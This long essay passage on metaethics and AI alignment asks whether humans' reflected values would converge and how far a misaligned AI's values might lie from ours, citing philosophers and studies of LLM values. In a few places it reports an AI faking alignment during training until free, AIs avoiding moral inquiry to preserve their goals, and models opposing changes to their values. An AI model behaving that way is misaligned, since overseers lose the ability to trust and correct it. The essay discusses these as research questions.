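| Moral facts exist, and learning them moves any rational agent | Converge | Converge |
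| Moral facts exist, but an agent can know them and not care | Converge if human nature makes people care | The AI may know the facts and ignore them |
| No moral facts exist, but shared psychology brings people together | Converge | Diverge, unless the AI starts out enough like us |
| No moral facts exist, and shared psychology isn't enough | Diverge | Diverge |

The middle two rows are the only ones where human values stay together while an AI's end up elsewhere, and both depend on an assumption about human psychology. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that readers who find moral realism confusing can treat the dispute as one about predicting whether humans, aliens and AIs would all arrive at the same values under the right conditions, or only beings that started with similar values would, and whether we would endorse the values they arrived at.

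### Truths that would move any reasoner

Michael Smith's version of the dispositional theory, described earlier, ties rightness to the desires that all rational creatures, including artificial ones, would have if they reasoned well. *Against Coercion* (2026) explicitly concludes that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want, and will disagree with the designers only where their own list of values is wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) more cautiously suggests that if some moral judgments are universal, an AI that tests its views against reasons and counterexamples could converge on them as people do, at least until it greatly surpasses people in moral ability.

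Realism of this kind defeats premise 3, but it also removes the usual reason for fearing a superintelligent AI's values, so using it to exempt other people from the argument also exempts the paperclipper.

Philosophers have looked for goals so strange that no rational agent could have them. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about what Tuesday will feel like, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. If he was right, perhaps wanting to turn everyone into paperclips is irrational too, and a superintelligence wouldn't want it. Nick Bostrom replied that the man could still be extremely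 good at getting what he wants, and that an AI needs only this kind of rationality to be dangerous.

Sharon Street worked through how someone indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would have to live. Her example, Hortense, schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the stages of such a person's life as effectively at war with each other. Petersen concludes that Hortense is incoherent and may not even be a single agent.

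But Street was defending the man's rationality, and she also described a coherent version of him. In this version, evolution has produced a being whose psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but doesn't mind it. His indifference to future Tuesdays makes sense. Petersen accepts this, because the being really wants to avoid distress, and pain causes him none on Tuesdays. The original example looked irrational because the man's goals at different times conflicted, and this being has no such conflict.

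Street calls such beings ideally coherent eccentrics. If they are possible, then consistency alone doesn't guarantee that all agents will share the same values. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, who argued, following Kant, that an agent who acts on a consistent policy is already committed to morality. Caligula is human, so the example counts as much against convergence among people as against convergence between people and AIs.

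### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

Petersen thinks coherence could still make an AI ethical if the AI had certain further beliefs that any superintelligence would have. He argues that most goals are vague. An AI told to maximize paperclips has to decide whether staples count, and whether a 20-nanometer paperclip that could never hold paper does. If paperclips have to be useful, the AI can't turn all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI must work out its final goal for itself.

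In Petersen's account, an AI can revise its final goal by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, much as Scrooge discovers that he values good company more than money. This coherence standard is his answer to what he calls Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change an agent's goals unless another goal is already in place. The dilemma is that if the AI revises its final goal because the goal fails some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

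The rest of the argument extends this search for coherence to other agents:

1. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves.
2. Software can copy and split itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same connection runs backward, to the humans who built it. Their goals are evidence of what its own goal is, and may even be part of it.
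4. No sharp line separates its designers' goals from those of everyone else. An AI that a mad scientist built to take revenge on an office supply store would therefore have to consider other people's goals too.
5. Working out one's own goals by finding the most coherent way to reconcile everyone's goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

This would make the values of people and AIs converge without any independent moral facts. Each step is open to question, though, and Petersen gives the conclusion only about a 30% chance. He makes an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, an AI with that goal might not need to work out what it wanted, and Petersen thinks we would still be in serious trouble.

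The third step is especially doubtful. People are also products of an earlier process, and most don't conclude that they should want what their ancestors wanted, let alone have as many descendants as possible because natural selection shaped them to. An AI might take the same attitude to its makers. Petersen could reply that natural selection has no intentions for people to inherit, but their ancestors did have intentions. The fifth step is also open to doubt, because an AI could reconcile conflicting goals in many ways, and coherence may not favor any one of them.

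### Truths an agent could ignore

Realists disagree about whether believing a moral claim has to motivate the believer. Internalists say it does, so someone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. Externalists say a person could believe this and be no more reluctant. If externalism is true, an AI could know more about ethics than any philosopher and still care only about paperclips.

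In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Steven Byrnes gives sociopaths as real examples of something close to this. He notes that some are highly intelligent and successful but feel no guilt or compassion. He says that trying to persuade them to be kind because it is right doesn't work, and mostly teaches them to manipulate people better. His evidence for this claim is thin, since he only thinks he read it in a popular science book. A realist could also reply that sociopaths don't really grasp the moral facts. Still, sociopaths make it hard to argue that intelligence alone leads to kindness.

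Internalism wouldn't necessarily make an AI safe either. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because its future self will be more likely to achieve them if it still has them. An AI that expected a moral discovery to turn it against paperclips would therefore have a reason not to investigate moral questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people do something similar when they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

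For humans' idealized values to converge while a misaligned AI's diverge, most people would have to care about doing what is right, whatever it turns out to be. This differs from caring about particular things they believe are right. For example, a woman may want only to help the poor, or she may also want to do what is best in general and so would change her plans if she learned that something else was better. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people have the more general desire. They also expect that the true moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as weird or even alien. On their account, realism makes people more likely to come to hold the same moral beliefs, but less likely to want to act on them.

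Realism also changes what counts as a good outcome. If I am an anti-realist, my own idealized values are the standard, so an AI that carries them out can't disappoint me by much. If moral facts exist, my values could be as far from the truth as anyone else's, and even the future I would build might be worth little. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar problem for engineers. If realism is true, aligning an AI with the right values means estimating them, but realism doesn't specify what they are, and realists disagree radically about this.

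### Agreement among humans only

The remaining way to argue that humans' idealized values would be close to each other but far from an AI's is to accept anti-realism and rely on human psychology. Yudkowsky takes this approach in his account of Bob and Sally, who are arguing about a morality they probably share. His account needs no moral facts beyond what human minds would work out after correcting their errors.

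Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that anti-realism makes such agreement unlikely. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, relative to a person, if that person prefers it. People's preferences differ, partly because each person cares much more about avoiding starvation themselves than about people in general avoiding it. A subjectivist can appeal to idealized preferences instead, but then has to say which process of idealization counts. If one process is objectively correct, the subjectivist has reintroduced the kind of fact that subjectivism was meant to avoid. If each person chooses their own process, their idealized preferences may still differ.

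Moorhouse and MacAskill also list many "free parameters", questions that reflection would leave open. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If experiences have no objective quality that shows how valuable they are, the two have only their shared human preferences to guide them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the two people's chance of agreeing to the chance that they would pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

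People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as how to trade off different goods and exactly how quickly the returns on each diminish. Reflection also leaves choices open, such as how far people are willing to move from their present values.

This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but two different needles can be almost equally good. It also matters whether people have to agree on everything. Suppose a future depends on 20 questions, and two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. An AI with a 50% chance on each question would agree with a given person on all 20 about once in a million times. If a single disagreement is enough to ruin the future, the other person would probably ruin it and the AI almost certainly would. If each agreement adds some value by itself, the expected number of agreements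 matters, which is 18 for the other person and 10 for the AI.

### Whether anti-realism leads to the conclusion

Anti-realism removes one reason for people to converge, but it doesn't show that they won't. Almost everyone hates being burned, and we can explain why without moral facts. Even if there are many fixpoints, different people may still reach the same one. The toy model has three, for example, but everyone who starts above 0.5 ends up at the same one.

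Anti-realism also doesn't show that an AI's values must end up far from humans' values. If the outcome of reflection depends on where it starts, it matters how people build the AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge when they learn from human writing, because people's arguments and answers contain both. Byrnes, who describes himself as firmly anti-realist, expects an AI to lack kindness if nothing in its code or training would produce it, but he calls that "a very big 'if'". His disagreement with the paper is about how AI training works and doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist.

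An anti-realist can also value other people getting what they want. Suppose 70% of Ann's score for a future depends on how well it suits her own tastes, and 30% on whether the people in it are living as they would choose on reflection. Ben's ideal future might score only 0.02 out of 1 on her tastes, but if everyone in it is living as they would choose on reflection, her total score is about 0.31. Anti-realism allows Ann to have this preference but doesn't require it.

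She might also accept that her own values are partly a matter of chance. If she is content with any of several values she might have ended up with, she may or may not be content with some of Ben's as well. The blogger nostalgebraist objects that anti-realism turns people into soldiers who kill for their own flag even though they know they would be fighting for the other side if they had been born there. Byrnes accepts the comparison and says that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value suffering, but since he wasn't, he will oppose it as hard as he can.

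Anti-realism is therefore compatible with both attitudes, and neither involves a factual mistake. Premise 3 needs support from psychology, and premise 2 depends on a person's particular values. An anti-realist who cares a lot about other people's wishes, or has broad tastes, can accept that nobody's values will match hers exactly without concluding that everyone else is a paperclipper.

### Betting on convergence

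Someone who doesn't know whether people would all reach the same values through reflection might decide to act as if they would. If they would, there may be a lot to gain by reflecting for a long time and acting on the result. If they wouldn't, no end point is more correct than another, so we may seem to lose nothing by deferring to reflection.

Lukas Gloor, replying to Carlsmith's earlier essay on idealized values, pointed out that a person with firm convictions does have something to lose. Suppose Ann already has strong views about what the future should contain. With invented scores, her choice might look like this:

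| | Reflection converges | Reflection doesn't converge |
|---|---|---|
| Ann defers to reflection | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ann acts on her convictions | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first column uses the values everyone would share after reflection, and the second uses Ann's present ones. If the two scales are comparable, which is debatable, she should defer only if she thinks the chance of convergence is above about 55%. If she had no firm convictions, both scores in the second column might be 0.3, and deferring would be better however small the chance of convergence was.

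An AI's developers could make a similar bet by giving it a procedure for moral reflection instead of a list of values. *The Specification Trap* considers this a stronger response than an appeal to moral realism, because it at least provides a method. But the developers would still have to choose the procedure and set its free parameters. In the toy model, a small difference in the rule can determine whether everyone converges on the same values.

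It also matters whether the bet is on convergence among people or among all rational minds. If people don't converge, the future is left to humans who disagree with each other, perhaps badly, whereas a mistaken bet on all rational minds could leave it to a paperclipper. Even Petersen thinks people should be very careful.

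## How far from ours a misaligned AI's values would be

Whether I should fear a misaligned AI much more than another person depends on how good the AI's ideal future would be by my values. A misaligned AI's goals can differ from what its makers intended by a little or a lot.

### From distorted human values to paperclips

The paperclipper, a hypothetical AI that tries only to make as many paperclips as possible, is an extreme case because its goal has nothing to do with anything people care about. Training could also produce AIs whose goals are distorted versions of human ones.

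| What the AI wants | What it might build | Relative value for me |
|---|---|---|
| What I want, with slightly wrong weights | A flourishing civilization with too little privacy | Possibly close to 1 |
| What I want, minus one ingredient | Art and science that nobody is conscious of | Down to 0, if the ingredient is indispensable |
| A stand-in for what people want, such as approval or profit | Galaxies of minds that exist to click "approve" | Near 0, unless something good comes as a side effect |
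| Something unrelated | Paperclips | 0 |
| The reverse of something people want | Suffering for its own sake | Below 0 |

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, takes the stand-in case seriously. He thinks people who trust AIs to want worthwhile things are comparing them to children, and that corporations are just as good a comparison. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its own strange version of profit. That might be valuable, but he sees no reason to assume so.

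The paperclipper is also extreme in how hard it pursues its goal. Grace (2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*) points out that no physical system can fully maximize a utility function, because the calculations are intractable. She imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, and never consider controlling people's brains with nanotechnology. Such an AI is safer because it optimizes less, whatever its values are. But premise 1 is about agents that optimize hard, so Grace's argument doesn't apply to it.

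### The accidents behind kindness

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned AI's values would be very far from ours. They start from the account of empathy described earlier and point out that an AI can't use its own mind as a template for people's. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't learn that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to model, from scratch, something unlike itself.

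Yudkowsky and Soares trace other values to similar accidents. Friendship grew out of a need for allies, and romantic love out of human mating patterns. These feelings blurred into general goodwill because they evolved before our ancestors were smart enough to work out whom it was useful to help. A species that became good at mathematics before it evolved such feelings might have evolved instincts that tracked exact relatedness, favoring a relative who shared 50% of its genes over one who shared 12.5%, and ignoring everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, but they think such care is much more likely in evolved aliens than in an AI.

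They compare the AI to a robot arm. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and a supply of blood. But biological arms have those features because they were easy for evolution to produce, and a metal arm works without them.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all people equal helped end most slavery, and they doubt that every route would have led humanity to the same view. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event. They conclude that raising an AI like a child wouldn't give it a child's values.

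All this is good evidence that training doesn't repeat the process that produced human values, but weaker evidence that training can't reach a similar result another way. A critic could still say that an AI that has learned to talk like a kind person has copied only how such a person talks, without the values behind it.

Nearly everyone has a human brain, so the accidents of evolution separate AIs from all of us, but the accidents of history also separate people from each other. If my belief in equal rights depends on one religion's history, some of the billions of people with a different history may not share it even after reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like this. They note that legislators with very different outlooks agreed to act on leaded gasoline once it was clear that it damaged children's brains, but they don't expect people's values to overlap perfectly even with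 perfect knowledge. They reply that most people would still choose a future in which not everyone dies. They are probably right, but people who agree on that could still disagree about what to do with the galaxies.

### Learning from examples

The main reason to expect a misaligned AI's values to be closer to ours is that today's AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will suggest machinery and suppliers. It won't suggest feeding people into the factory, because it picks each step to be plausible by standards it learned from people. The paper puts the probability that it would suggest using people at zero, which is too confident. The example also concerns a plan written for a user, which may differ from what a powerful AI would do for itself.

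Grace makes a similar point about value fragility. She compares Yudkowsky's examples of a missing value to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Image generators don't leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces, without picking the best ones, and they all look normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She thinks a system that learns from many examples makes much smaller errors.

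She uses $d$ for the distance between the values the trainers aimed for and the values the AI learned, and expects $d$ to shrink with more data. People probably learn many of their values from examples too. If so, the differences between people's values come from a similar process and may be about as large as $d$.

Grace mentions one important exception, which is that an AI might understand it is in training and act out the desired values until it is free to pursue its own. Its behavior in training would then provide almost no evidence about its values, which could be anything.

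The comparison to faces also has a problem. An image generator produces *typical* faces, whereas premise 2 is about optimization. If a program searched all possible images for the one that a face detector scored highest, the winner might not look like a face. Training keeps errors small on average across the examples, but Ben's ideal future was guaranteed to be good for Ann only if their scores stayed close on every possible outcome. This objection applies to Ben as well, since he also learned his values from a limited number of ordinary cases. But his brain probably fills the gaps in much the same way as Ann's, which gives him an advantage over the AI.

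### Three meanings of "human values"

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, thinks a common argument about AI risk relies on an ambiguity. The argument is that humans share something called human values, that it would be catastrophic if AIs lacked them, and that they are such a narrow target that AIs will probably miss. Barnett replies that "human values" could mean three things, and that on each reading one of these claims fails.

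"Human values" might mean the goals people pursue in their own lives, such as wealth and happiness for themselves and their families. But people don't share these goals. Almost everyone alive a hundred years ago has died, and on this reading their values disappeared with them, which would make the passage of time a catastrophe. The term might instead mean the rules people use to get along, such as those against murder and theft. People do share these, but many alien societies could plausibly invent them too, so they aren't a narrow target. Or it might mean a culture's languages, tastes and customs, but changes in those wouldn't be catastrophic.

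A commenter objected to the second reading, arguing that people have never applied their rules against murder to animals, and that AIs might likewise have excellent rules for dealing with one another that didn't cover us. Barnett answered that AIs will probably inherit the idea that humans are legal persons, because they will learn from our data and take over jobs in our economy.

A fourth reading of "human values" is what people would want, on reflection, for the future as a whole. The argument about paperclippers depends on this reading, and Barnett's three readings don't settle whether people share these values or how narrow a target they are. But he shows that anyone who calls human values a narrow target has to explain how the values of eight billion different people all fall within it.

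### Successors we might accept

In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be content to leave the universe to. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI's future is worth 1, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9. He guessed, very tentatively, that the value of unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about 25% of what we lose by failing to align them. He added that he might revise this figure to 0 or above 90% after more thought.

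In his main example, which is deliberately odd, a civilization that doesn't know how to align an AI simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear, then hands them the real world. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive someone else's, and none would have to run the 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations could accept a world without giving one up, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated beings would do the same for others.

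These beings would be unaligned, since nobody designed their values, but those values would come from the same kind of process as ours. One reader objected that beings selected for their kindness are effectively aligned. If so, "aligned" can include beings whose values nobody designed. Christiano still prefers an aligned AI to a good successor, because an aligned AI would leave people time to think before making any irreversible choice.

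### What models say they value

Researchers can now study some of these questions in existing AIs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs winning the right to own property. The study presented pairs in both orders and used each model's choices to fit a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Larger models also agreed more with each other, probably because they learn from much the same data.

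Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities GPT-4o assigned to different numbers of lives in different countries, and estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, but were also more opposed than smaller ones to having their values changed. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses the same kind of forced choice to show how newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, rank prominent people, companies and countries.

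Valuing lives of one nationality ten times as much as those of another is a serious distortion, but a paperclipper would not value lives in themselves at all. GPT-4o's answers would belong in the first row of the table above, although their weights are more than slightly wrong.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers gave each model 150,000 queries and placed the models and respondents in the same ten-dimensional space. Each dimension is one of the basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence or power.

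| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Between two people, on average | 0.527 |
| From the human average to: | |
| Closed-source models, on average | 0.984 |
| Open-source models, on average | 0.752 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the furthest listed) | 1.505 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Hunyuan 7B (the closest listed) | 0.410 |

The first row is a distance between individuals, while the others are distances from an average. After correcting for this, a typical closed-source model is roughly 1.05 from a typical person, about twice the distance between two people.

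That gap is much smaller than fears of a paperclip-maximizing AI would suggest, but these distances don't measure relative value. A survey designed for humans wouldn't include a question about whether anyone in an ideal future should be conscious, so an AI could match people on all ten dimensions and still not care about that.

Developers' choices also affect how far an AI's values are from ours. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an investigation by *The Economist*, which gave questions from the same survey to 25 frontier models. According to the investor Tunguz, most models' answers were secular and favored self-expression, and were far from those of most countries' populations. But two DeepSeek models were at opposite ends of the secular-to-traditional scale, and one of them was almost identical to GPT-4o.

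*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) measured beliefs about the world instead of values. On average, eight models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than 5,171 adults had. The researchers also tested one Llama model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. It scored within the human range on three of the four scales before that training, and below the range on those three afterward. In this one case, learning from human writing gave the model roughly human beliefs, and later training moved it away from them.

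Later training can have worse effects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite research in which further training on a narrow task brought out a misaligned persona in a model, and the persona appeared far beyond that task. If a model picks up such a persona from human writing, its values may be closer to people's than a paperclipper's are, but that isn't reassuring, because human writing depicts plenty of sadists and a sadist's ideal future scores below 0.

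### What models do

A model's stated preferences may have little influence on its actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated seven models' preferences about which people and animals to save and which policies to adopt. The estimates correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if a model's entry won.

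If the models' preferences motivated them, they should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. But judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred that work only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Models did write worse when the prize would fund something harmful, and their work then beat the version with no prize only 40.5% of the time.

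A paperclipper, by contrast, would write an excellent grant abstract if it expected paperclips in return. These models' preferences are consistent enough to fit a utility function, but they don't seem to motivate the models in this way. That could change as developers train AIs to pursue goals over longer periods. Some links between preference and action already exist. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

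### What models might value on reflection

The argument is about what an AI would value after reflecting and gaining enormous power, not what it says or does now. Models don't yet reason about ethics consistently. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models working through moral problems in four steps switched from one main ethical theory to another at more than half of the transitions between steps. Only 16% to 18% of the chains of reasoning kept to one theory throughout. This looks more like the tangled minds Soares describes than like Clippy, which has a single goal stored in one place.

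In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, wrote drafts, tested them in conversation, and either adopted a new version or declared it had finished. In some of the 54 runs the models had no assigned goal, and in others their goal was to make themselves happier or better.

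Two Claude models stopped in every run, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds. In one of those rounds, the model announced a "remarkable evolution" after changing little more than headings and adjectives. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, even after a hundred revisions.

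This is mildly encouraging, because the models could have written anything and wrote down values that most people would recognize. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. Rewriting a prompt also leaves the underlying network unchanged, so the same network evaluated every draft and might keep mentioning values like honesty whether or not it acts on them.

Other forms of reflection give different results. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages. Several drifted into what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state of profuse gratitude and abstract, meditative language. The conversations changed the models' answers about the world and made their responses to hazardous requests safer. So AIs' reflection seems to be path-dependent too, and we would have to decide which procedures count as reflection,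 as we would with people.

The distance also depends on what we extrapolate. If idealizing an AI means developing the values it expresses in its behavior, a current model and a person might end up fairly close, because the model learned those values from people. If it means developing whatever produces the behavior, they could end up far apart, since an AI that acts kindly might care about something else. Nobody can yet identify an AI's underlying goals well enough to tell whether they would end up close to ours. People's motives can also differ from the values they express, but because human brains are alike, similar behavior is better evidence of similar motives in people than in AIs.

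### Whether an AI could come closer than a person

Grace argues that human values on reflection form a region, not a point, because different people would reach different values. A misaligned AI's values could fall inside that region, and the AI would then be no worse for me, on average, than a randomly chosen person. Its values could even match ones I might reach myself, if my reflection could go several ways.

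An AI could also be closer to my values *because* it is misaligned, since "misaligned" means that its values differ from the ones its developers intended. Suppose developers who share Ben's values try to build an AI that cares about happiness and contact with reality, but it learns to care only about happiness. It then fills the universe with blissful minds in experience machines. Ben and the developers score this future near 0. Ann, who cares only about how happy people feel, might score it at 0.95, well above the 0.7 she gives Ben's ideal future.

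How often this would happen depends on the kind of error in training. If training distorts human values, the result will probably suit somebody, and people with unusual values might be better off under the AI's values than under most of their neighbors'. Zhang and colleagues found that most frontier models were closest to a type they call the Dynamic Challenger, who values novelty, power and independence. Only about 10.5% of people belong to this type, and some of them may give survey answers closer to a model's than to the average person's. If training instead produces goals unrelated to human ones, the AI's values will be far from everyone's.

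For many people, the value of a misaligned AI's future depends heavily on whether anyone in it is conscious. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggests that people often assume unaligned AIs would create little of value because they picture a paperclip maximizer. He thinks unaligned AIs could well be conscious, perhaps more so than humans if their minds are more sophisticated. Even someone who thought these AIs were only 70% likely to be conscious would have to count the value of their experiences.

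But the chance that the AIs are conscious is only one factor. For a utilitarian, the expected value of their future, as a share of the best possible, is roughly that chance multiplied by the share of the maximum possible happiness they would create if conscious. If the chance is 70% but an AI that isn't aiming at happiness would produce only 2% of the maximum as a side effect, the expected value is 1.4% of the maximum. Making consciousness certain would raise this only to 2%. Christiano similarly separates *being* good, in the sense of having a life that matters, from *wanting* good. He thinks the AI's preferences matter much more for the long run, and worries that people will feel sympathy for an AI and take this as a reason to let it do what it likes.

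Barnett's best reply is that most humans don't try to maximize happiness either. If Ben spends his galaxies on monuments and family estates, a utilitarian might score his future at 0.02 as well. So a strict utilitarian could see little difference between other people and a misaligned AI, while someone who also values friendship, knowledge and art could see a large one, since people are much more likely than the AI to pursue these for their own sake.

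Consciousness can also make the outcome worse. Pain apparently evolved in animals because it controls their behavior efficiently, and an AI that needs billions of workers might use it for the same reason. If the AI didn't care about their suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design, and the result would be worse than a universe of unconscious paperclip machines.

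## Respect for other people's wishes as a difference from the paperclipper

Either a misaligned AI or another person might use the galaxies for nothing I value. But the paperclipper would also kill everyone on Earth for their atoms, and most people wouldn't, even those whose ideal futures don't appeal to me. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the sequel to *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that this is a real difference between humans and paperclippers, and that it is easy to miss if we think of AI risk only as a contest between utility functions.

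### Two fears

Carlsmith separates two fears about misaligned AI. One is that it will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values will determine what happens to the rest of the universe, and that the result will be nearly worthless. People often combine these into a single fear that the AI will have the wrong values, since an AI with the right values would presumably cause neither outcome.

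Ordinary ethics treats violating someone's boundaries very differently from merely having different values. Boundary norms forbid killing, stealing and coercion even between people who agree about little else, and they let victims go unusually far to defend themselves. If five people break into a woman's house to kill her, she may kill all five if nothing else will save her, but if she is dying and five people are blocking the road to the hospital, she may not run them over. It is much less clear that she may use force against someone only because he would do something pointless with a galaxy.

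Hanson had made a related argument fifteen years earlier in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), which compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to move to. Most emigrants would choose a country based on whether they could make a living and whether anyone would rob them, not on its answers to the World Values Survey. He thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, where it matters most that the locals respect the property of people who have little to sell.

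Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that sharing values can make one kind of conflict worse. If my rich neighbors love sea views as much as I do, they will outbid me for the beach house. If they prefer mountains, I might get it.

Peaceful trade is still a modest hope compared with what people want from aligned AI. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy with what she would gain if the economy wanted above all to please her. It is also unclear why a very powerful AI would obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes that, at first glance, such an AI would take a person's property whenever that was more profitable than leaving her to work, though its author had come to trust law somewhat more than this suggests. If no one can enforce the law, it protects people only to the extent that agents obey it even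 when breaking it would benefit them. Carlsmith thinks many humans are such agents.

### Why a utilitarian has the paperclipper's problem

Human bodies are a very inefficient way to produce happiness, so a total utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn everyone into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith points out that replacing pleasure with something richer doesn't avoid this problem, because the people now alive are unlikely to already be part of the ideal arrangement of matter, whatever it is. An agent that values only its favorite arrangement will therefore want to take them apart, however good that arrangement is.

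A rule against killing would prevent this if it had no exceptions. But many people think killing is permissible when enough is at stake, for example to save a million lives. Carlsmith notes that the hedonium at stake could easily exceed a threshold like that. People usually set these thresholds with emergencies on Earth in mind, where far less is at stake than a galaxy of hedonium.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to behave like this. In an interview that Carlsmith describes, Yudkowsky asked the podcast host Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by extremely slow aliens whose society does something like factory farming. He accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens on his way out. As the previous section described, Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to be nice in this way by default. If he is right, other people differ from a misaligned AI in this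 respect even if they disagree with us about what to do with the galaxies.

For Carlsmith, being nice includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. The aliens don't want to die, and that is already a reason not to kill them. Their preferences are also a reason not to enslave them, and to help them when helping is easy.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that this caricatures utilitarians. He said most of them would add up what everyone in a society wants, and nearly everyone wants to be left alone in their own home, so utilitarianism already includes a good deal of personal freedom. This is closer to preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences rather than maximize pleasure. Carlsmith thinks a pure version of that fails too, partly because of the preferences of people who don't exist yet. With enough power, a pure preference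 utilitarian might replace humanity with trillions of beings who want only something very easy to provide. Counting only the present members of society would prevent that, but this is an extra rule that protects people because they already exist.

### Humans who like paperclips

To separate the two fears, Carlsmith imagines a human sect that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their garages, and the richer ones own warehouses.

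By ordinary liberal standards, this isn't a problem. One neighbor listens to noise music, another collects stamps, and another watches bad television while drunk. Nobody thinks they should be forced to change, though a strict utilitarian might regret that none of their backyards contains hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Now suppose the sect is more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. Its members make everyone richer and healthier, and every trade they make is honest and voluntary. They gradually come to own most of the capital, and within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will continue to respect everyone's rights. They will hide no suffering or slavery in their paperclip piles. Other people will keep secure backyards that are huge by today's standards, but nearly all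 the galaxies will become paperclips.

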